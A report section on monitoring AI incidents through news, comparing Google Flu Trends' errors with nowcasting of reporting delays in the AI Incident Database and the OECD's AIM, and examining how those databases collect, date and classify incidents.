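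Seasonal influenza is a hard test for a news monitor because it comes every year and journalists may not find it very interesting. The researchers expect news monitoring to work better for a disease like Ebola. They also looked only at the number of reports, but an analyst who read them might have noticed an unusual one before the total rose.

FluNet is itself incomplete because it counts only people who sought care and were tested. France reported cases only from October to early May, and Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam reported so few that it was hard to detect any outbreaks with the method. The researchers suggest that no disease has a proper gold standard, but they consider FluNet good enough for judging when influenza seasons start and end.

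### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known attempt to estimate case numbers from online activity. It used Google searches rather than news to estimate the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes every week. The CDC's figure has a lag of one to two weeks, while Google's estimate was ready in about a day.

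Google's engineers began with 50 million common search queries. They tested each one separately against CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that together gave the best match. They then fitted a simple equation:

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε

Here Q is the share of all searches that used one of the 45 queries, I is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and ε is the error. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), a standard transformation for modeling proportions. The engineers estimated α from past data and then kept it fixed, which assumes that the relationship between searching and illness stays the same. If healthy people start searching for flu symptoms because they are worried, Q rises and so does the estimate of illness.

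Choosing from 50 million queries also makes it easy to find some that match by coincidence. One of the 100 best matches was "high school basketball", which is played during influenza season. The engineers left it out of the final model, but a less obvious coincidence would have been harder to spot.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with ten seasons of official data. The original model's R², the proportion of the variation that two series share, was 0.91 for the years used to fit it and 0.64 once it was running live. The model failed worst in spring 2009, when a new H1N1 virus caused a pandemic. CDC's figures rose sharply in late April, but Google's estimates for May to August stayed below the normal level for the time of year. Over the whole wave, Google's measure of excess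 illness was about 3% of CDC's.

Even so, the R² for that wave was 0.91. Correlation measures whether two series move together and ignores their scale. If the true figures for three weeks were 2%, 4% and 6%, estimates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% would correlate perfectly with them but be too low to use for planning. Olson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should also check when an outbreak starts and peaks, and its total size. The same caution applies to the correlations from Haiti, where coverage and cases rose together but at different speeds.

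*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google released a new model in September 2009, fitted partly to data from the start of the pandemic. The new model reproduced the spring wave well at national level, but by then the engineers already knew about the wave.

Google made a bigger error in the winter of 2012–13. For the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated 10.56%, while CDC's figure was 4.52%. In *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of what went wrong, Copeland, Romano and colleagues put the largest earlier error at 1.13 percentage points. Olson and colleagues found that Google overstated excess illness over the whole season by a factor of 2.7. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that Google also placed the peak three weeks late.

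*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) reports that the estimates were already too high in 2011–12. They were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

### Why the estimates drifted

Copeland and colleagues blame media coverage. They think worried people read about influenza and searched for it without being ill. When the New York Times named one of the queries in 2008, searches for it increased immediately. Google's engineers had built software to remove sudden spikes, and in their experience, spikes caused by news coverage lasted three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searches continued all season, and the software did not treat them as a spike.

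*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes at least part of the errors to changes in Google's search engine. Google announced in 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Either change could have increased searches about influenza without anyone becoming ill. This would help explain why the errors lasted two years, which is longer than a media panic usually lasts. Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders could not establish how much each cause contributed.

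More frequent updating would have reduced the model's error but not fixed it. When Copeland and colleagues refitted the same model to data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, still far above CDC's 4.52%. A different statistical method brought it down to 5.82%. They also proposed measuring news coverage of influenza and giving less weight to certain queries when coverage was high.

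That proposal uses news volume to measure public attention, whose effect the engineers wanted to remove from their estimates. A news monitor has no separate measure of attention, because the articles it counts are themselves a result of it. News articles are not fully comparable to searches, since journalists may check a story before publishing it, while anyone can type a query. But Haiti's December peak suggests that the relationship between articles and cases can also change within a few months.

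### Adding recent official counts

Later models reduced these errors by using CDC's latest figures alongside the searches. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, describe one called ARGO, which has roughly this form:

estimate for week t = μ + Σ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βₖ Xₖ,ₜ

In this equation, yₜ₋ⱼ is CDC's figure from j weeks earlier, Xₖ,ₜ is this week's share of searches for query k, and μ is a constant. The model re-estimates all the weights every week from the previous two years of data, so a query that stops matching the official figures loses its influence. In an average week, only 14 of the 100 available queries had a nonzero weight.

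Yang and colleagues compared several methods with the crude guess that this week's figure will be the same as last week's. In the table, a value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than this guess.

| Method | Relative error, 2009–2015 | Relative error, 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's official figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends alone | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Last three official figures | 0.96 | 1.19 |
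| Last three official figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Google Flu Trends alone had more than twice the error of repeating last week's number. Searches still seem to contain useful information, since ARGO did much better than the method that used only three recent official figures. But some of that advantage comes from ARGO's use of older official figures, which reflect the usual seasonal pattern, so the table does not show how much the searches added.

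Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think critics have judged the service too harshly. They point out that Google designed it to supplement official surveillance, and that the CDC's first figures are also inaccurate because some clinics report late. When they combined Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of official figures, the mean squared error fell by 44% in ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012–13.

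They also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's first figures, but their tables appear to support a narrower claim. The corrected estimates had a mean squared error of 0.215, against 0.301 for forecasts based on earlier official figures. CDC's first figures had an error of 0.143 over a similar set of seasons, but came out about a week later. The corrected estimates were therefore useful until CDC published its more accurate figures.

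McGough, Brownstein and colleagues (2017) tested news in the same kind of model. In *Forecasting Zika Incidence in the 2016 Latin America Outbreak*, they tried to predict weekly suspected Zika cases in Colombia, El Salvador, Honduras, Martinique and Venezuela, where official counts typically came out at least three weeks late. They used recent official counts, Google searches, Twitter posts where they had enough, and case counts that HealthMap had gathered from news reports.

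Adding the news data reduced the relative error by 7% at best and increased it by as much as 60%. McGough and colleagues later found that the news figures ran two to three weeks behind the cases, which removed most of their advantage over the official counts. They suggest that shifting the news data back by that amount might improve the predictions. Several of the researchers worked at the hospital that runs HealthMap, so they had little reason to understate its usefulness. Their result applies to case numbers quoted in articles, though, and the number of articles might have behaved differently.

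### What researchers used the counts for

Google's engineers used CDC's figures to choose the queries and fit the model. Evaluators later compared the model's estimates with the same figures and found that the estimates had become inaccurate. The service never replaced the counts, because Google could offer it only in countries that already had official influenza data, as Copeland and colleagues acknowledge.

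The search data alone would probably not have revealed the error in 2012–13. Google's estimates rose and fell much as they would in a real influenza season, and anyone with only those figures would have concluded that the season was by far the worst in over a decade. The improved models also needed official counts, both to adjust their weights and as one of their inputs.

Almost nobody has counts of AI harms comparable to counts of disease cases, apart from the crash reports that self-driving car companies must file. If a monitor finds twice as many AI incidents this year as last, the reason may be that editors have become more interested in the subject. The number of stories might still follow the amount of harm fairly well, but there is no official data to check it against. Google Flu Trends matched official data closely for several seasons before its largest error, and a similar error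 in a monitor of AI incidents would not show up.

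## Nowcasting: correcting for reports that have not yet arrived

Even without official counts, researchers can use the dates in AI incident databases to estimate one source of error, the delay in reporting. The latest months almost always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did, because reports about them are still coming in. If AIID listed twenty incidents for January and fifteen for April, April might have had fewer incidents, or some of its incidents might not have reached the database yet.

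Reports can take days, weeks or months to reach an incident database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which gives AIID's yearly totals, warns that the figures for past years may still change. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) describes the same problem in databases of publicly reported cyber incidents, where late reports can falsely suggest that incidents are becoming rarer.

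Nowcasting means estimating the present level of something from incomplete or indirect data. Google Flu Trends did this with searches. Epidemiologists also do it using only the reports they have so far and how long earlier reports took to arrive.

### The reporting triangle

Suppose it is the end of April and a database began collecting incidents in January. In this invented example, each row covers the incidents that happened in one month, and each column gives the number that reached the database after a particular delay.

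| Month of incident | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| February | 10 | 6 | 3 | ? | 19 |
| March | 12 | 8 | ? | ? | 20 |
| April | 15 | ? | ? | ? | 15 |

Epidemiologists call the filled cells a reporting triangle. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the aim of nowcasting as turning this triangle into a square by estimating the cells that are still empty.

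January's row is complete, so it shows how quickly reports arrive. Half of January's incidents reached the database in the same month, 80% by the end of the next month, 95% a month after that, and all of them by the end of April. Suppose that the other months follow the same pattern. Let N be the number of incidents from a given month that will eventually reach the database, and F the share of them that should have arrived by now. The database should then contain about N × F incidents from that month. Calling the actual number n and rearranging gives the basic estimator:

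estimated N = n / F

This gives 19/0.95 = 20 incidents for February, 20/0.80 = 25 for March, and 15/0.50 = 30 for April. The raw totals fall by a quarter between January and April, while the estimates rise by half.

April's estimate is the least certain, because half of the estimated incidents are not yet in the database. The estimator also cannot correct a count of zero. If the database had no April incidents yet, the estimate would be 0/0.50 = 0, however many reports were still to come.

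In practice, researchers would estimate the shares from many completed months and would need to decide how long to wait before calling a month complete. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) stresses that the model's maximum delay must be long enough to cover the real delays. If five more incidents from January turned up next winter, the database would have had only 40% of that month's incidents by the end of January, not 50%, and the estimate for April should have been about 38.

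### Bayesian versions

The basic estimator produces a single number and doesn't indicate how far off it might be. Bayesian methods estimate a range by treating each empty cell as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) writes this as

p(missing counts | known counts) = ∫ p(missing counts | θ) p(θ | known counts) dθ

where θ stands for all the model's parameters, such as the level of disease and the typical delays. Nobody can solve the integral exactly, so a computer approximates it by simulation. It draws a set of parameters that fits the known counts, then uses them to simulate a number for each empty cell. Adding up a row gives one possible total for that period. After many repetitions, the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. The simulated numbers come from a negative binomial distribution,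 which allows counts to vary more than the simpler Poisson distribution does.

McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, point out that many nowcasting methods ignore how an infectious disease passes from earlier patients to later ones. Their method uses the recent course of the epidemic as well as the reporting delays. This helps most with the latest row of the triangle, where few reports have arrived.

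New York City's health department used that method early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* later compared the department's nowcasts for March to May 2020, when the median delay was two days, with the confirmed case counts. The nowcasts were more accurate when the model used the previous two weeks of data rather than three, and a negative binomial distribution rather than a Poisson one.

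The argument for using recent counts to estimate current ones is weaker for AI incidents than for epidemics, because voice-cloning fraud does not spread from one victim to the next. The number of frauds might still change gradually as more people start using the software. But if a new tool caused a sudden jump, a model based on gradual change would probably underestimate it at first.

### How long self-driving incidents take to appear

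Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied nowcasting to AIID. One of their two case studies covers 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. They found that a log-normal distribution described the delays better than two alternatives. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so most delays are fairly short and a few are extremely long. The fitted curve has a mean (μ) of 2.84 and a standard deviation (σ) of 2.59 on the logarithmic scale. With delays in days, the share of incidents that should have appeared after d days is

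F(d) = Φ((ln d − 2.84) / 2.59)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Putting in different values of d gives these results:

| Days since the incident | Share expected to have appeared | Number to multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7.3 |
| 7 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 30 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 90 | 74% | 1.4 |
| 180 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 365 | 88% | 1.1 |

Suppose AIID contains three self-driving incidents that happened 30 days ago. The curve shows that 59% of such incidents appear in the database within 30 days, so the estimated total is 3/0.59, or about five, and two more will probably be added. If the three incidents could have happened on any day of the past month, some would be only a few days old. The average share would then be about 44%, and the estimate would rise to about seven.

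The median delay on this curve is only 17 days, while Abraham and colleagues report an average of 170 days for the actual incidents. A small number of very late reports, which are also the hardest to correct for, must account for much of that average. The researchers adjusted only the most recent six months because 95% of the observed delays were no longer than that. But their fitted curve puts only 82% of delays within 180 days and takes more than three years to reach 95%, so if the curve is right, the adjustment covers too short a period.

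Even with a perfect delay curve, an estimate based on three incidents would not be very precise. If the true total were three, there would be a 20% chance that all of them had already appeared. If it were ten, there would be about a 7% chance that three or fewer had appeared. Three incidents are compatible with any total from three to ten. With 300 incidents, the estimated total would be about 512, with a 95% range of roughly 475 to 550.

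AIID never has more than four self-driving incidents a month, far fewer than 300. In the study, 57% of months have none, so the basic estimator would leave those months at zero. The curve is also uncertain. If it is based on one delay for each of the 75 incidents, the true share after 30 days could be anywhere from about 50% to 68% from sampling error alone.

It is also unclear which delays went into the curve. Abraham and colleagues define the delay as the report date minus the incident date, but the 75 incidents have 565 reports. For nowcasting, only the first report of each incident should count. Counting an article about a trial three years after a crash would make AIID seem much slower than it was.

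### Deepfakes and the date of the incident

The other case study covers 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, often of real people. For incidents after 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and an average of 17 days. Of these incidents, 97.7% appeared within four months. They suggest that the database captures public concern about deepfakes almost in real time.

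That may be true of some incidents. A fake video of a politician can spread within hours, and journalists may write about it the same day. It seems less likely for fraud, since a company that has paid a scammer may not realise it for weeks and may not want to tell anyone.

The short median could partly come from how editors date incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can find it. If they can't, they may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the main article. An incident dated by its first report has a delay of zero, even if the harm occurred earlier.

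For example, an employee might send money to a scammer on 1 February, and a newspaper might report the case on 20 May without saying when it happened. If the editor enters 20 May as the incident date, the recorded delay falls from 108 days to zero and the incident counts towards May instead of February. A nowcast based on many such entries would treat recent months as nearly complete when they were not.

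The guide confirms that editors may do this but doesn't say how often they do, so the effect of this practice on the deepfake median is an inference. The current version also dates from October 2026, after the study's data ended, and editors may have followed somewhat different rules before then. One could check this by counting how many deepfake incidents have the same date as their first report, then recalculating the median using only entries whose sources establish when the event happened.

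Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Whose Risks Count?* that incident dates are often late. They combined 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIM and a similar public collection, AIAAIC, and found the date the harm began for 4,276 of them. When an incident also had a date in the database, that date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days.

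This figure does not apply directly to deepfakes in AIID because it combines three databases and many kinds of harm, including some that continued for years before anyone noticed. Harms for which only the year is known are also dated to 1 January, which lengthens the gap. Still, a typical gap of about four months between the start of a harm and its listed date makes it risky to assume that incident dates are accurate to the day.

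Growth in the number of incidents can also make delays look short. A deepfake from August 2025 could be in a dataset ending in September 2025 only if someone reported it within a few weeks. Suppose half of all incidents are reported immediately and half a year later. Among incidents from the past year, researchers would see only the ones reported immediately, and might conclude that there is never a delay. AIID's deepfake incidents surged in 2023, which left little time for long delays to show up for many of them.

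Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that very late reports would make their correction too small. They adjusted the last four months of deepfake counts and capped the adjustment at a factor of five. Only a month that was less than 20% complete would need a larger adjustment, which would be surprising if the typical delay really is one day.

Estimating how complete the AI Incident Database is today also requires the date on which each incident entered it. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines reporting lag as the time from the incident to the publication of its first report, but an editor might not add that report until several weeks later. Measuring the delay only to publication will therefore make the latest months look more complete than they are.

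Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a patient's date of first symptoms is missing, and *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* presents a model for such records. If AIID's editors marked which incident dates are substitutes, a similar model could treat the true dates of those incidents as unknown, instead of assuming that each incident was reported on the day it happened.

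### When reporting gets faster or slower

The basic estimator relies on new reports arriving as quickly as old ones. In the invented triangle, the 15 incidents from April became an estimate of 30 because only half of January's incidents had appeared in January. If extra editors had raised that share to 75% in April, the true total would be 20, and the estimate would be 10 too high. If the editors had fallen behind and the share had dropped to 25%, the true total would be 60.

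Changes like these are likely with AI incidents. Before 2019, AIID's deepfake incidents often had delays of several years, because people found out about them long afterwards. News interest can also produce long delays at any time, for example if a widely covered fraud leads reporters to look for older cases. New reporting laws could speed up some kinds of reports but not others.

Disease modellers usually deal with changing delays by giving more weight to recent data. The mpox researchers fitted their model only to the most recent days, up to the maximum delay they allowed. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which the delays can change over time. A simpler approach multiplies an estimate for each week by a fixed share for each delay. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) notes that this has worked for dengue and influenza but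 works less well when delays change during an epidemic.

Using only recent data leaves less data for estimating delays. *Bayesian imputation of COVID‐19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag* describes the length of the data window as a trade-off in the New York method, because the model has to estimate both the trend and the delays from the same window. Health departments can manage this trade-off when they receive hundreds of cases a day. AIID's self-driving incidents average about seven a year, so a one-year window would contain almost no data for estimating a delay curve.

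Researchers could get larger numbers by combining different kinds of AI incident, but reporting delays probably differ too much between kinds. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* found that delays vary by industry even among cyber incidents. Abraham and colleagues list changing delays as a problem for future work, with editorial changes and new regulation as likely causes.

Asking the people who handle the reports about changes in their work may help. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* attributes much of its method's strength to modellers working alongside the teams that collected and processed the data, which let them adjust the model as soon as those teams changed something. AIID's editors know when they have cleared a backlog or taken on new staff, and modellers could use that information even when there are too few incidents to detect the change statistically.

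### Late, missing and wrong reports

Nowcasting estimates how many incidents will eventually reach the database. Suppose that M harms happen in a month, that a share r of them will ever reach the database, and that a share F of those have arrived by now. The database should then contain about

n = M × r × F

incidents. Dividing n by F gives M × r, and the delays contain no information with which to separate the two. If 200 harms happen, 10% will ever reach the database and half of those have arrived, the database contains 10 incidents and the estimate is 20. The result would be exactly the same with 1,000 harms of which only 2% ever reach the database.

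For AIID, r depends on at least two steps: journalists must cover an incident, and someone must submit it to the database. Daniel Atherton, one of AIID's editors, told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those are submitted. If journalists became twice as likely to cover a certain kind of harm, the nowcast would double even if the harm had not changed. According to an AIID blog post, nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from its records. Abraham and colleagues found that delay did not explain why AIID's self-driving incidents matched mandatory crash reports so poorly.

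Disease nowcasts have the same limit. New York's nowcasts estimated confirmed cases and left out infected people who never took a test. Health officials can estimate those missed infections separately, for instance by testing a random sample of the population for antibodies, but there is no comparable way to find people harmed by an AI system when nobody reports the harm.

Researchers could at least check whether an AI nowcast predicts late reports correctly. AIID publishes copies of its database, so researchers could take one from a year ago, estimate how many incidents from that period were still missing, and compare the estimate with the number editors have added since. A close match would show that the delay curve works but give no information about r.

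Some reports are wrong. AIID records public allegations without deciding whether each is true, and Atherton and McGregor describe what editors should do when later reporting undermines one. If new reports suggest that a supposed deepfake is genuine, for example, editors may have to reclassify or remove the incident. Nowcasting makes such errors larger. In the self-driving example, three incidents became an estimate of about five, but if one of the three later proved not to involve AI, the estimate should have been 2/0.59, or about three.

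*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts somewhat probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That seems plausible for raw counts, but treating a nowcast as a lower bound is less safe, because a delay curve that overestimates the number of late reports can push the estimate above the true number of harms.

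## How existing systems find AI incidents in the news, and how they have been tested

Nowcasting can estimate only the incidents that will eventually reach a database, and that depends on how people or software screen the news. AIM automates this screening almost entirely, while human editors choose the entries in AIID.

### How AIM processes a story

AIM's articles come from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event, and tags the event with related concepts. AIM receives only events with an AI tag, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving car. The OECD's methodology page describes the later steps. As an invented example, suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian in Lisbon and twelve news outlets report it.

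If the articles describe the machine without mentioning AI or anything closely related, Event Registry may not tag the event, in which case AIM will never receive it.

If the event does have a tag, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, reads Event Registry's summary and removes the event if it seems unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Using the small model first makes it cheaper to process about 1,000 AI events a day, but any incident it wrongly removes never reaches the larger model.

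A summary can be misleading, so the models also classify each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If seven of the Lisbon articles describe the injury and five only discuss the dangers of delivery robots, the event remains an incident. If none of the articles qualifies as an incident or hazard, AIM drops the event. Voting protects against one badly written article, but it does little if all twelve outlets copied the same mistake from a news agency.

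Another model, o3-mini, then writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the severity and the type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software picks by each outlet's rank in its own country. The model does this only once, when the event enters AIM, so if the pedestrian died a week later, the entry might still describe an injury.

In the last step, the software checks for duplicates. It converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar numbers. If o3-mini labels one of them as describing the same event, AIM merges the two. Otherwise, the Lisbon accident becomes a new entry.

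AIM runs this process daily on events from one to four days earlier, which gives journalists time to cover a story and Event Registry time to group the articles. This puts AIM at least a day behind the news. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to form a separate event, so news coverage of a later lawsuit over the Lisbon accident could add a second incident.

### Ten or thirty entries a day

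The methodology page lists AIM's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in a summary table, but as an average of 30 in a note below the table.

The running total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) has grown by about 33 entries a day since September, so the figure of 10 may be out of date. The total was about 17,048 in mid-September 2026, about 19,565 on 2 December and about 19,660 by 5 December, which is an increase of about 32 a day over the last three days.

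AIM's total is harder to interpret over longer periods. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, a 2024 paper by Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, some of AIM's developers, reported 12,883 entries at the end of August 2024. The total rose by only about 4,200 in the next two years, or fewer than six a day. At 30 a day, it would have risen by more than 20,000. AIM may have found fewer incidents at first, but the OECD also replaced the classifier in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries with the new method, which probably removed many of them. Differences between AIM's totals from different years may therefore partly reflect this change rather than changes in the news.

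The OECD has not documented any change of method in 2026, and its methodology page had the same text in September 2025 as in December 2026. However, the explanations attached to AIM's newest entries mention two categories that are not on that page, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". Either the OECD has changed the models' instructions without announcing it, or the page never described them fully. This matters for anyone studying trends, because a new category for unwanted stories could suddenly reduce the number of recorded incidents.

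Of the 17 newest entries on 2 December and the 17 newest on 5 December, AIM labelled 20 as hazards and 14 as incidents. Several of the hazards are warnings from well-known people or institutions, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates, the head of MI6 and Denmark's central bank, but a warning about AI risk is hardly an event that could lead to an AI incident. Two of the entries describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. AIM labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident even though bank staff and police stopped it before the victim lost any money, but it labelled an unsuccessful cyberattack on Greek ministries a hazard.

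This sample is small, but a much larger study also discarded many entries. Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's reports for actual harm and for a contribution from AI, then merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents up to early September 2026, about 36% of the total that AIM showed later that month. The rest included hazards, which AIM collects on purpose, and incidents also in AIID or AIAAIC, which the researchers credited to those databases, so not all of them were mistakes. Still, counting every AIM entry as a harm would greatly overstate the number of harms.

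### How editors build AIID

Anyone can send AIID a report through a web form or browse the AI news digest on its website. Editors review each submission before it enters the database, and they also find much of the material themselves. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), most submitters send only one report, while the top submitters, some with hundreds of reports, are current or former editors.

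In March 2025 the AI Incident Database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. By 19 September 2026, the numbering on its front page had reached incident 1697. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents between May and July, or about 1.6 a day, up from 109 in the previous three months. AIM adds about twenty times as many entries.

The highest report number in AIID is only a rough guide to the database's size, because the numbering probably has gaps. Report numbers had reached 7,977 by September, but *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counted 6,173 reports in May. That count is probably reliable, since McGregor directs the organisation behind AIID.

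Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Atherton and McGregor define an entry as the record of a specific harmful or near-harmful event or "traceable episode", to which editors can attach any number of reports. This definition works well for a car crash. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) discusses harder cases, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The harm built up over a long time, so an editor would have to choose which date to give it.

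Other harms happen repeatedly. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous advice to 500 people, editors could not realistically research and write 500 entries. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed the term "variants" for incidents that have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. It also proposed a looser category, "issues", for reports that do not meet the criteria for an incident. The editors have kept both terms. As a result, an entry may represent one injured person or hundreds, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out.

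The criteria also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", with editors accepting or rejecting reports under a growing set of rules. A story the editors rejected a few years ago might qualify now, which would raise the number of recorded incidents even if incidents had not become more common.

### What the accuracy scores measure

The OECD has published accuracy scores for the classifier that AIM used until November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a language model that read one sentence at a time and estimated whether that sentence described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot in a sentence about a fatal crash.

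The developers trained the model on 766 examples of incidents and 996 of non-incidents. They tested it on another 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents chosen to resemble real incidents. The model's precision (positive predictive value) was 89% and its recall (sensitivity) was 90%, both calculated on labelled sentences rather than events in the world.

With those scores, the model must have found about 221 of the 245 incidents and wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 non-incidents, a false-positive rate of 29%. Precision was still high because almost three-quarters of the test examples were incidents, which left few non-incidents to flag wrongly. Incidents make up a much smaller proportion of real news.

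Suppose that a monitor reads 1,000 AI news events in a day and that 10 of them are genuine incidents. It has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags only 2% of the other events. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when incidents are rare:

| | Monitor raises an alert | Monitor raises no alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine incidents | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other AI news | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
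| Total | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 29 alerts are genuine, a positive predictive value of 31%. To reach 89% with the same recall, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one of the 990 other events, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1%. AIM's old classifier probably did better on ordinary news than on the difficult test examples, but the published scores don't show how much better.

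A more basic problem with using these scores to judge a monitor is that the test used sentences journalists had already written, so it measured only how well the software classified news text. If 100 people are harmed in a month, journalists write about 20 of them, and the software recognises 18 of those stories, its recall is 90%, but its sensitivity as a detector of harm is 18%. Testing the classifier on more sentences would not reveal the harms that journalists missed.

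The old software was also much worse at describing incidents than at finding them. It assigned the correct level of severity in 76% of cases but the correct type of harm in only 57%, so a chart of financial or psychological harms based on those labels would not be very reliable. The country it assigned could also be wrong. Grobelnik and colleagues report that AIM listed two incidents for Slovenia, one of which concerned Microsoft's growing carbon emissions. The article mentioned Slovenia only in a sentence comparing the company's electricity use with the country's. The developers suggested manual checks as future work.

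The methodology page has no scores for the language models that AIM has used since then. The nearest equivalent may be a test of GPT-4o in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). One of the researchers labelled 300 news articles by whether they described any effect of AI, good or bad, and GPT-4o had an average precision of 81% and recall of 83% against those labels. Identifying any effect is easier than identifying whether a harm occurred. This test also had few opportunities for false alarms, because 77% of the articles described an effect.

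The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which eight language models and expert reviewers classified incidents from AIID. The test can help researchers choose a model for sorting incidents, but every incident in it was already in the database. None of these tests measures how many harms a monitor misses, or whether it flags the harms it does detect before a formal report appears.

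### Which harms reach the news

Databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are slow or spread out, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian will almost certainly make the news, but hiring software that rejects slightly too many older applicants every month may never make it, because no single applicant has much to tell a reporter.

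AIID has missed some incidents for years because they were reported in languages that few people were checking for it. Between February and April 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for AIID and found a series of apparent deepfake scams that the database had missed. They used the faces of local doctors and celebrities, and many promoted medical products. One Croatian case, with the footballer Luka Modrić, dated from 2023, and several Bulgarian ones were from 2024. HealthMap had the same language problem with dengue in Sri Lanka.

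A researcher who compared the number of Balkan entries in AIID before and after those searches might wrongly conclude that fraud had spread to the region. Readers can avoid this mistake because Atherton discloses the searches.

AIM covers a wider range of countries, and its newest entries include stories from South Korea, Vietnam, Hungary and Egypt. But of the 34 entries from early December, AIM assigned 13 to the United States, one to Africa and one to Latin America. Some of this imbalance is reasonable because many large AI companies are American. The same pattern would also appear if AI harmed as many people in Nigeria as in the United States but fewer journalists wrote about them, and AIM's data don't show which explanation is correct.

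Allaham and colleagues studied what the press covers, using English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The press wrote most about a broad group of "societal risks" and least about environmental ones, and the balance varied with the outlet's political leaning. An incident's chance of reaching a monitor may therefore depend partly on whether it involves a subject that news outlets tend to cover.

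After selecting outlets, the researchers had links to 163,314 articles but could retrieve the text of only 42,853, mainly because the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. A monitor limited to free articles would have a similar gap, and it might well miss the outlets that can afford long investigations.

Journalists' interests can also affect whether entries describe harms or predictions. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases for harms to workers. AIM had 600 American entries between January 2023 and August 2024 that listed workers as affected. It classed 35% of these as future threats, compared with 25% of all AIM entries. In arts and entertainment, the share was 70%. Ledford found 57 labour-related incidents among AIID's 721, after excluding speculation about the future. The counts of 600 and 57 use different criteria and periods,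 so they do not show that AIM is better at finding harm to workers. Part of the gap probably comes from articles about jobs that AI might replace.

### Searching public posts for scheming

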